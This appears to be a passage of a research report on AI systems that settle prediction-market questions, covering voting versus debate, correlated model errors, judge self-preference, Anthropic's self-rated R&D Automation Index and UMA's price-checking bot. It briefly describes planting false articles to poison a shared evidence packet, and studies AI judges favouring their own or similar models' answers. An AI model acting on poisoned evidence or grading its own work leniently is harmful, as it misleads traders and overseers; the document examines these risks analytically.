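The example of a shared misreading is a question about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. It asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from the programme. According to the packet, the House bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate bill would cut over $200 billion more, for a total of roughly $825 billion. All three models interpreted this correctly but still answered no, because no source confirmed that a bill had become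 law.

The evidence was also partly at fault, because the packet lacked the one fact that the criteria required. The models were right not to assume it, but the lack of confirmation did not justify a "no" either. They had an indirect clue in the market's resolution date, which Kota gave them. KalshiBench ends in November 2025, more than a year before the question's deadline, and Kalshi was very unlikely to have settled the market so early unless a bill had been enacted. But a resolver that reasoned this way would be relying on the verdict it was supposed to reach independently.

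A fourth example, which Kota calls hallucination, is harder to classify. The question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model misread "Star" as a performer. The other two reported that the sources did not mention the word. The thesis's sample commands limit each source to extracts of at most 2,000 characters, so the models may have seen only part of the lyrics.

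In all four examples the models answered "no" and Kalshi's answer was "yes". The design probably contributed, because the models had to choose an answer even when the packet didn't settle the question, and the prompt told them to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous. A model will usually choose "no" when the evidence shows no sign of an event.

Errors also clustered within markets, which fits the idea that packets caused many of them. The 1,189 questions come from 703 markets, 486 of which supplied two questions each, such as whether each of two companies would go public. Both questions in a pair received the same packet. In the voting arm, the system got both wrong in 39 of these markets, compared with about 11 expected if errors were unrelated. But the two questions also share a subject, which could make both hard even with a good packet.

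*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) shows how to separate the two causes by using test claims for which annotators have marked the necessary evidence. A wrong verdict can then be traced either to a search that missed this evidence or to a model that misjudged it. One search found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Further searching took two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. A second search is useful only when the first has missed something, as it did for Powell.

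Nobody has marked Kota's packets in this way, so it is unknown how many of the 114 unanimous errors came from each cause. The experiment also can't show what would happen if each model searched for itself. One of three searches might have found Powell's name, but that model would still have lost the vote 2–1. Separate searches could also hurt accuracy if some models search badly. FutureSearch's agents searched separately, but they all ran on one model and worked on questions that agents had already screened, so their results do not show this either.

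A shared packet is also easy to attack. Kota notes that someone could plant a plausible false article for the search engine to find, and every model would then read it. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that answer financial questions, tests this kind of attack with a passage that contains a wrong number. One check is whether the number in the answer appears in the passage the model read, so an answer copied from the false passage will pass. Another check compares the answer with the original passage and would catch the error, but a working resolver rarely has a copy that it knows to be correct.

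### Did debate spread the errors?

In the first round of the debate arm, each model answered alone. In the second, it saw the same packet again, along with the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning. It was instructed to change its answer only if it found a specific mistake in its own reasoning or had overlooked specific evidence in the packet. Debate could therefore correct a misreading of the packet but not add facts missing from it.

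Debate was 76.11% accurate and got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote. Chance does not explain the gap. On the 1,170 questions that Kota compares directly, the majority vote alone was right on 117 and debate alone on 37. The thesis attributes the drop to "persuasive error propagation", in which a correct model switches to the answer of a confident but mistaken one.

The record of changed answers does not support this explanation. The models gave 3,567 answers in the first round and changed only 88 of them. Of those changes, 45 were for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two correct answers. Even if every bad change had reversed the majority and no good change had, the majority would have got 45 fewer questions right after debate, rather than 81 fewer.

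Subtracting the net changes from each model's final score shows how accurate it was before it had read anyone else's reasoning.

| Model | Voting arm | Debate arm, first round | Debate arm, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

In the debate arm's first round, each model was already 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than in the voting arm. All three models agreed on 1,002 questions in that round and were right on 80.2% of them, compared with 88.3% in the voting arm. That makes 198 unanimous errors instead of 114. On the questions where the models at first disagreed, the debate arm ended with 86 errors and the voting arm with 89. The debate arm's extra errors were therefore almost entirely on questions where the models agreed from the start and had nothing to debate.

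Something must have differed between the two arms before the debate began. Kota describes the first round as identical to independent voting, but the prompts printed in the thesis are different. The debate prompt instructs the model to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and to reason step by step. The voting prompt also refers to the provided evidence, but without the word "only". The stricter wording may have discouraged sensible guesses when the packet contained little evidence, though other differences between the runs could have had the same effect. A change of OpenAI model between the arms would not be enough to explain the drop in accuracy, because DeepSeek and Llama became less accurate too.

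Kota kept the answers to every question, so a majority vote on the debate arm's first-round answers would isolate the effect of the debate. Rerunning the voting arm with the debate arm's first prompt would show how much the prompt's wording matters.

Kota also argues that debate harmed the OpenAI model most because its errors were the least correlated with the others', so the other two models, whose errors were more alike, could persuade it to abandon correct minority answers. In debate it changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones. This may be a real effect, but if both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. In the voting arm, the other two models outvoted it on 101 questions and it was right on only 47 of them, so giving up its minority answers would help about as often as it hurt.

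*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) would predict nearly equal numbers of good and bad changes. It models an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Whenever the agent hears an answer from another agent, it adds one to that answer's count. If the others are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself, their answers will arrive in the same proportions as its existing counts. Its belief may move towards or away from the truth in a particular debate, but on average it stays where it was, which makes the process a martingale.

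Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting on seven sets of test questions. With five copies of a small Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a simple majority vote 76.9%. The models were small and the questions were mostly exam-style rather than resolutions, but the results still support Kota's advice to prefer independent votes, which also cost less. They give no reason to think debate makes a resolver six or seven points worse.

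Kota suggests that debate works in arithmetic because agents can check each step, whereas a persuasive misreading of ambiguous news is hard to refute. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because most of the loss occurred before the debate started.

### Which verdicts should go to people?

Since voting corrects so few errors, its main value may be in deciding which questions a person should check. Kota uses whether the three models agree and how confident they are on average, with the median of 0.91 separating high confidence from low. The error counts in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies.

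| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Accuracy | Errors | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% | 12 | 47 |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% | 102 | 4 |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% | 20 | 2 |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% | 69 | 2 |

If people reviewed only the 211 questions with split votes, they could correct at most 89 of the 203 errors, or 44%. This is more than the 22% that the shared-draw model predicts, because hard questions produce more splits.

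Knowing the models' confidence makes it much easier to predict whether their verdict is right when they agree, but barely helps when they split. Under the stricter policy, the system settles only the unanimous, high-confidence questions, which make up 47% of the set. People review the other 626 questions, which include 191 of the 203 errors. This would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 for the whole set, at the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch measured for careful manual resolution. If the reviewers made no mistakes, overall accuracy would be 99.0%.

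The remaining 12 errors are verdicts that all three models gave with high confidence. Nobody would review them under this policy, unless perhaps a trader who had lost money objected. The 95% interval for the error rate (12 in 563) runs from about 1.2% to 3.7%, and it should be wider because many of the questions come in related pairs. Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure its accuracy, so a market operator would have to retest the threshold on new questions.

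Other studies have found that the value of agreement depends on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when all four models on a panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a similar limit for three runs of one agent. With three of the models tested, unanimous answers were right 87–88% of the time, close to the 88.3% in Kota's voting arm. The agent was consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of tasks, and no rule based on disagreement can detect those errors.

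Kota proposes letting the models abstain. This would probably have helped with the S&P 500 and Medicaid questions, because the models noticed that the decisive evidence was missing and had to pick an answer anyway. It would have been less useful for the Powell question, because the packet contained several credible lists of hosts and the models had no obvious reason to think anything was missing.

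To find errors like that one, someone has to search again without relying on the packet, and has to include some questions on which the models agree and are confident. A random sample of 100 of the 563 would contain about two of the 12 errors. Checking it would leave most of the errors uncorrected, but repeated samples would show an operator over time whether the error rate is still near 2%.

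## Experiments on shared mistakes and on models judging their own work

Kota's error correlations come from three models, one search engine and one exchange. Other researchers have compared hundreds of models, mostly on exam questions with known answers. The models in these experiments don't have to search for evidence, but the results show which models share the most mistakes and what happens to a model's score when a similar model grades it.

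### How often do two wrong models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers stored by two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They left out the other questions because two good models agree on most of them by being right.

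Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers often include a tempting wrong option that people would choose too. Differences between pairs are more informative. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement with the other features held constant.

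| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, two strong models from different companies share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. This may be because strong models miss only the trickiest questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may pick those more often.

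Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A panel that included both would in effect count one model's vote twice.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. On a question that the judge gets wrong, a model gains credit if it makes the same mistake and loses credit if it is right. The error in its score is therefore

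judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right)

The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, since a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer that it does not know is correct.

In a further experiment, choosing accurate judges mattered more than choosing varied ones. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues simulated employers who hired on these ratings. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. But among the employers who used models, those with each AI company's latest model hired the best applicants, as judged by people, even though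 the latest models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity because it rises with accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

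CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns. If one model gives two options 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Chance agreement assumes that the models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. For accuracies a and b and m wrong options per question, it is

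ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/m

Here "accuracy" means the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a CAPA of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models pick the same option on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.42. If each is right only half the time, chance agreement is 0.333 and CAPA is 0.70, because the models must be making many of the same mistakes to agree so often.

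Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA reduces to an older measure, error consistency, when the answers are yes or no without probabilities. For two equally accurate judges, error consistency equals the error correlation defined earlier. Kota's DeepSeek and Llama have nearly equal accuracies, and both measures are 0.69 for them.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark, in two formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. In the other format, the models answered in their own words, and nine judge models marked those answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones.

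One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the weaker model higher.

Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to it averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve high marks and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for between an eighth and two-fifths of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained. The effect was generally weaker for larger judges but appeared in all nine.

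This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The judges also had no answer key or documents to consult, which may have affected the size of the bias.

In a separate analysis, Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the researchers do not think difficulty explains the trend.

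The models in this analysis date from about 2024. Hossain and colleagues found about 1.4 effective votes among three leading 2026 models, which fits the trend, but this is a single measurement on a different task.

Judges can make fewer shared mistakes even when their errors are more correlated. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of questions. If better models are each right 95% of the time and the correlation rises to 0.7, both are wrong on 3.6%. However, the second judge now repeats 72% of the first judge's errors, up from 60%, so a smaller share of errors leads to a disagreement that someone could notice.

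### Preferring one's own answer, with and without good reason

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise and favour their own text, a tendency now called self-preference. According to Kim and colleagues, many researchers use a separate model as the judge to avoid this bias. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this helps less if the separate model makes similar mistakes to the model it judges.

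In the usual test, a model judges two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and researchers count how often it picks its own. A high count alone is weak evidence of bias, because a strong model's answer may really be better, and with an essay there is often no independent way to tell. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore uses tasks whose answers can be checked, to separate justified preferences from harmful ones.

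For example, suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own, and exactly one answer in each pair is right. Its own answer is right in 70 pairs, and it picks its own in all of them. It also picks its own in 12 of the 30 pairs where the other answer is right. It has picked its own answer 82 times, but 70 of those choices were correct. The harmful part is the 12 wrong choices, which make up 40% of the 30 pairs where its own answer was wrong.

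In the 2025 experiments, stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on items where the judge had itself performed poorly. It decreased when the judge wrote out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict.

The judge could still have made those 12 wrong choices for either of two reasons: it favours its own text, or it doesn't know the answer and so can't spot errors in anyone's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two by replacing the judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from a model of similar ability. If the judge in the example also picked the other model's wrong answer in 11 of 30 pairs, authorship would explain only about one of its 12 mistakes.

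With this control, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, seven of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers, and Qwen2.5 models did so consistently. The control also changed which models looked most biased, with Qwen2.5-72B moving from third-lowest to highest on programming tasks.

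Self-preference is therefore real for some models and tasks, but earlier tests often misclassified a judge's inability to identify the right answer as self-preference. Using a different model as the judge can remove self-preference, but a model of similar ability may be just as unable to identify the right answer. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same credit whether the cause is self-preference or this inability.

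### Claude's ratings of its own share of research

Anthropic has used its Claude models to rate how much of its research Claude does. Anthropic introduced the resulting prototype, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far its staff thought current AI automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most for Anthropic's figures:

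- AL0: AI is not involved.
- AL3: AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

Anthropic reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

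Anthropic gathered the evidence from its own records, including Slack messages and other internal documents. Its own models then made the ratings, which the company notes as a caveat. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges a lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The main difficulty is the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because it depends on how closely a person directed the work. A Slack thread may show who wrote the code but not who had the idea. Taking the AL3-or-above share as 90%, about 64% of the work was at AL3. If Claude wrongly moved one in ten AL3 items up to AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true AL4 share s would satisfy

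s + 0.1 × (90 − s) = 26

which gives 18.9%. If it wrongly moved one in five, the true share would be 10%.

The low February figure is some evidence against such leniency. If half the work was already at AL3 in February, a rater that moved one in ten AL3 items up would have reported at least 5% at AL4, not under 1%. This argument works only if the same model rated both months with the same instructions and the records are comparable. If agents wrote more of the August documents, some of the evidence about Claude's role would be Claude's own account, which could mislead even a fair rater.

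To check the Index, an outside rater would need the instructions given to Claude, the list of tasks and the method of weighting them. The weighting matters because a share of tasks can differ a lot from a share of working hours. The rater would also need the underlying records and the freedom to choose which ones to sample. People should rate that sample before they see Claude's ratings, and should speak to some of the staff who did the work. A random sample of 100 items would estimate a 26% share to within about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 400 would estimate it to within about 4.

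METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey about its models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the detail and framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Interviews with staff are therefore most useful when they cover specific work that the rater can also look up.

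METR has since had much greater access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied unpublished data and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the conclusion as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports the claim that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because speed and the share of work that Claude leads are different quantities. A company could double its speed with AI that does large parts of every task under close direction but doesn't lead any of them.

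Giving outsiders access can change a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers outside both organisations still cannot repeat most of this work. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response ETV Bharat reproduces, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor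 measures such as the Index. These evaluators could rate a blind sample and publish only how often they agreed with Claude, which would reveal little about the research.

### What carries over to resolving questions

Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% agreement has no direct counterpart in resolving yes-or-no questions, because two resolvers that are both wrong on such a question always agree. The important quantity is how often they are wrong on the same questions, which CAPA and the error correlation both measure.

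The formula for a judge's effect on scores does carry over. On yes-or-no questions, a model's score comes out too high whenever it shares more than half of the judge's mistakes. In Kota's experiment, Llama shared 161 of DeepSeek's 209. If DeepSeek's verdicts had been the answer key, Llama would have scored 90.7% instead of 81.2%. If their errors had been independent, it would have scored too low, at about 70%. Shared mistakes can therefore make a resolver look reliable when another model audits it.

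The level of similarity measured in exams probably does not apply to resolvers, because exams mainly test what models remember. A resolver can open the agency's page and read that report Y came out on 30 December, even if it has never seen the report. Good evidence can remove an error that two models would otherwise share, but a shared search that misses the page can cause both to make the same error. Kota's measurements are a better guide for resolvers that share a search. Neither those measurements nor the exam experiments help with resolvers that search separately.

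Evidence also weakens the link between being bad at a task and being bad at judging it. A model that cannot solve an exam problem often cannot grade an answer to it either, because both depend on the same knowledge. But a forecaster and a resolver have different information, so a model that in October gave report Y a 10% chance of being published may easily recognise in January that it was. The link returns when the search finds nothing and the resolver goes back to forecasting. This is the main risk when one model does both jobs, as Gemini did for FutureSearch.

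Self-preference in the narrow sense requires the judge to see its own work. A resolver doesn't need to see forecasts, so a developer can easily prevent this kind of bias toward them by withholding them. Bias toward a question the model wrote itself is harder to prevent, because the resolver has to read the question. If the same model writes and resolves a question, it may read an ambiguous rule the way it originally meant it and fail to annul the question. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

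Long reasoning before a verdict might help a resolver that has misread its evidence, as the models did with the Medicaid bill, but it would do little when evidence is missing, as in the Glen Powell case.

A researcher could adapt the control for ignorance to resolution by taking questions that careful people had already resolved, having several equally accurate models forecast them, and then having each model resolve them from the same documents. If a model's wrong verdicts matched its own forecasts more often than they matched the other models' forecasts, using it as both forecaster and resolver would be distorting the scores. If they matched all the forecasts equally often, replacing the resolver with another of these models would not help, and the developer would do better to improve the search.

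## AI proposers on prediction markets that check their answers against the price

Unlike a model taking an exam, a resolver on a prediction market can use the price as evidence, because it reflects what people with money at stake believe about the answer. In 2025 UMA, the protocol that settles bets for Polymarket, built an AI agent that compares its answers with this price. UMA intended the agent to take over one step in a procedure that otherwise relies on people.

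### How an answer becomes final

UMA calls its procedure an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, a guide for traders, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's digital token debate the question for 24 to 48 hours, then vote over about 48 more hours.

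A proposer can answer yes, no, 50:50 if neither outcome applies, or "too early" if the event has not concluded. A proposer who is wrong or premature loses the whole bond.

The winner of a dispute receives half of the loser's bond. Someone with no bet on the market therefore risks $750 to gain $375, and if she thinks the proposal is wrong with probability q, disputing pays only when

375q > 750(1 − q)

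which means q must be above two-thirds. A trader who stands to lose $10,000 has a much stronger reason to object. An undisputed answer is thus one that nobody watching had enough confidence and motive to challenge, which is weaker than proof that it was right.

In a June 2025 post introducing the agent, UMA (2025) reported that 98.2% of answers went undisputed and that more than 80% of disputes were about timing, so about 0.4% of answers were challenged as inaccurate. UMA presents these figures as the human benchmark, but they measure only disputes, so a wrong answer that nobody noticed counts as a success. Few disputes reach a vote. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that 0.2% of contracts do, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. The report also found that some voters had bets on the outcomes they were deciding.

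Since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to restrict who proposes answers on a given market, although anyone can still dispute them. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) lists the requirement as five or more proposals in the previous six months, with at least 95% of them accurate. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August.

### How the Truth Bot reaches an answer

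UMA named its agent the Optimistic Truth Bot. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025), an earlier agent was only about 60% accurate, mainly because it could not reliably find up-to-date information. The Truth Bot's first version sent each question to the AI search service Perplexity in a single request. UMA's technical account (July 2025) describes the three layers that replaced this setup.

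A router first classifies the question as being about a price, a sports result or something else, then sends it to one of two solvers. For prices and sports, the first solver writes a short program that queries a data source, such as the cryptocurrency exchange Binance or a provider of live scores. For other questions, the second solver searches the web with Perplexity, and a filter deletes every sentence in the reply that lacks a link. If the classification is uncertain, the router uses both solvers.

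An overseer then checks the answer's format and dates, looks for signs of invented facts, and compares the answer with Polymarket's live price. If the price implies that the opposite outcome is at least 85% likely, the overseer marks the answer unsafe and sends the question back with a hint about what to fix. After four failed cycles, it can label the market "too early", wait five minutes and start again.

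The bot ran only after a person had proposed an answer, because UMA took this as a sign that the evidence probably existed. It then posted its own answer on the social network X. It had no bond at stake and did not affect payouts.

### What agreement with a price is worth

In its accounts of the bot, UMA does not say how often the price check rejected an answer or how many of the rejected answers were right. The analysis below concerns the bot's design, not a documented failure.

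Take the question of whether agency X will publish report Y by 31 December. The bot answers yes, while traders price "yes" at p, with a one-dollar payout. Suppose that the price is a fair estimate of the probability before the bot's answer, that the bot is right with probability a whichever way the truth lies, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the traders'. The probability that the bot's "yes" is right is then

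ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

| Accuracy of the solver | "Yes" trades at 15 cents | "Yes" trades at 5 cents | "Yes" trades at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 77% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% | 50% |

The overseer objects to a "yes" when the market price is 15 cents or less. At 15 cents, a "yes" is probably wrong if it comes from a solver that is right 70% of the time, but almost certainly right if the solver is right 99% of the time. A single threshold is therefore too strict for solvers with the best sources. It is still defensible, because another attempt takes minutes and a wrong payout can cost traders a lot of money.

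The check works best when traders know something the bot does not. UMA's examples are a faulty price from Binance and a garbled sports feed. Thousands of people may have watched the match, so the odds will conflict with the bot's answer, and the overseer will catch a mistake that rereading the feed would not reveal.

When the price agrees with the bot, its value depends on where traders got their information. Return to the search that finds only half of real events, in a set where 30% of events happen. After an empty search, there is a 17.6% chance that the event happened anyway. Suppose traders would notice 90% of real events on their own, and that the price stays low when they notice nothing. A low price then reduces the chance to

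0.30 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.70) = 2.1%

If the traders have read only the same articles as the bot, the price would have been low whenever the bot's search found nothing, so the chance remains 17.6%. The overseer sees the same low price in both cases.

Prices become harder to interpret when traders expect a particular resolver to decide the market. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, an essay on the blog of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes such prices as a mix of the event's probability and traders' beliefs about how a flawed resolver will rule.

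Suppose traders are 90% sure that report Y came out, but it is on a page that the bot finds only 10% of the time. If the bot's verdict were final and it never reported an event that had not happened, "yes" would be worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 cents. If the bot then finds the page and answers "yes", the overseer sends the correct answer back because the price implies a 91% chance of "no". The price is that low mainly because traders expect the bot to miss the page.

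Open disputes reduce this problem. If traders expected people to overturn a mistaken "no" 80% of the time, the contract would be worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 74 cents, and the overseer would allow the "yes". In 2025 traders also had no reason to predict the bot's answers, because those answers did not settle any contracts.

Retrying only the answers that contradict the price creates a bias even without such second-guessing. If a solver errs independently on 5% of attempts and traders are confidently wrong, the check rejects every correct answer and accepts the first wrong one. The chance of at least one wrong answer in four attempts is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. If all four are correct, the bot reports "too early" and has more chances to err in each later round until the price moves. When traders are confidently right, the check blocks all the solver's wrong answers.

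Over the first four attempts, the check therefore reduces the total number of wrong answers as long as confident traders are wrong in fewer than about 27% of markets (0.05/0.185). Well-calibrated prices would easily meet that condition, since an 85% favourite should lose at most 15% of the time. So the price check is probably worth having. But in markets with a confident price, the remaining errors all fall where the crowd was wrong, which is where an independent verdict would be most useful. In practice, the errors would also be less independent than this calculation assumes, because a retry may use the same source.

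For most surprising events, the price check would probably only cause a delay. News of report Y would reach traders, the price would rise, and the bot's "yes" would pass on a later attempt. Obscure markets with little trading are more concerning because their prices can stay wrong for longer.

The price check and the dispute process can also fail together. If traders believe a wrong answer, it will match the price and pass the check, and those traders will have no reason to dispute it. Someone who knows the right answer can profit by buying it at a low price and disputing the wrong one, but only if she is watching during the two-hour dispute window.

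### What the accuracy figures leave out

Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchain applications, published a similar test a few months before UMA did. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to resolve 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, searched through Perplexity or Google's Gemini, and read the full text of the cited pages instead of short extracts. The paper does not describe checking the answers against the market price.

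| Test | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UMA | All markets, just over 3,000 | about 78% |
| UMA | Leaving out "too early" and 50:50 | 95% |
| UMA | Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| UMA | Whether or how often someone says a word, leaving out "too early" | 72% |
| Vass and colleagues | All 1,660 outcomes | 89.3% |
| Vass and colleagues | Sports | 99.7% |
| Vass and colleagues | Cryptocurrency | 85.0% |
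| Vass and colleagues | Politics | 84.3% |

The gap between UMA's 78% and 95% accuracy figures shows how often the bot gave no definite answer. If it was right on 78% of all markets and 95% of those UMA kept, UMA kept at most 0.78/0.95 = 82% of all markets and excluded at least 18%, or about 540. Few of the excluded markets can really have been too early to settle, because people disputed fewer than 2% of human proposals for any reason. In most of them, the bot probably answered "too early" and people then settled on yes or no. UMA similarly says it designed the bot to avoid claims it could not fully defend. In some of these markets, the price check may also have rejected the bot's answers four times.

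On a live market, a bot that answers "too early" would not propose an outcome, which delays the payout but avoids paying the wrong people. The 78% figure therefore makes the bot look more dangerous than it was, while the 95% figure makes it look too useful because it leaves out timing, the cause of most human disputes. The bot also had help with timing, since a person had always proposed first.

An error rate of 5% would still strain the dispute process. The bot would get about 50 of every 1,000 proposals wrong, whereas people dispute about 18 of every 1,000 human proposals, mostly over timing. UMA lists how to motivate people to challenge mistaken AI proposals as an open question.

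A bot that checks the price after someone else has proposed an answer is also hard to score. Proposals are public, so traders can be expected to move the price towards the proposed answer, and about 98% of proposals go undisputed. A program that ignored all evidence and picked the side the price favoured might therefore score very well. To show what the solvers add, UMA would have to publish that program's score next to the bot's, along with the bot's accuracy without the price check. UMA logs the prompts and verdict of every run, so it may already have much of the necessary data. It was also considering starting the bot automatically once the odds suggested a settled outcome, which would mean using the price to select markets as well as to check answers.

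Vass and colleagues avoided the timing problem by testing on markets with known outcomes, which makes their 89.3% hard to compare with either of UMA's overall figures. They give no baseline, and a program that always answered "no" could have done well on part of the set, because a market with ten candidates produces nine "no" outcomes. A search made after a market has closed can also return articles about how it was settled.

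Chainlink's system searched the web and UMA's queried a data feed, but both were almost perfect on sports because match results are easy to find either way. On cryptocurrency, Chainlink's system fell to 85.0% and had trouble with complex price thresholds. UMA's system scored 99.3% on prices and sports combined, in a different set of markets. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it suggests that fetching the price directly avoids many of those errors. Kota later proposed doing this for questions about share indices.

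Neither approach solved the problem of questions that require counting. UMA's example is a market on how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally in Pittsburgh. The bot had to find the right video, get a usable transcript and count the phrase. Vass and colleagues give a similar example, whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and note that news articles rarely contain such counts because few readers want them.

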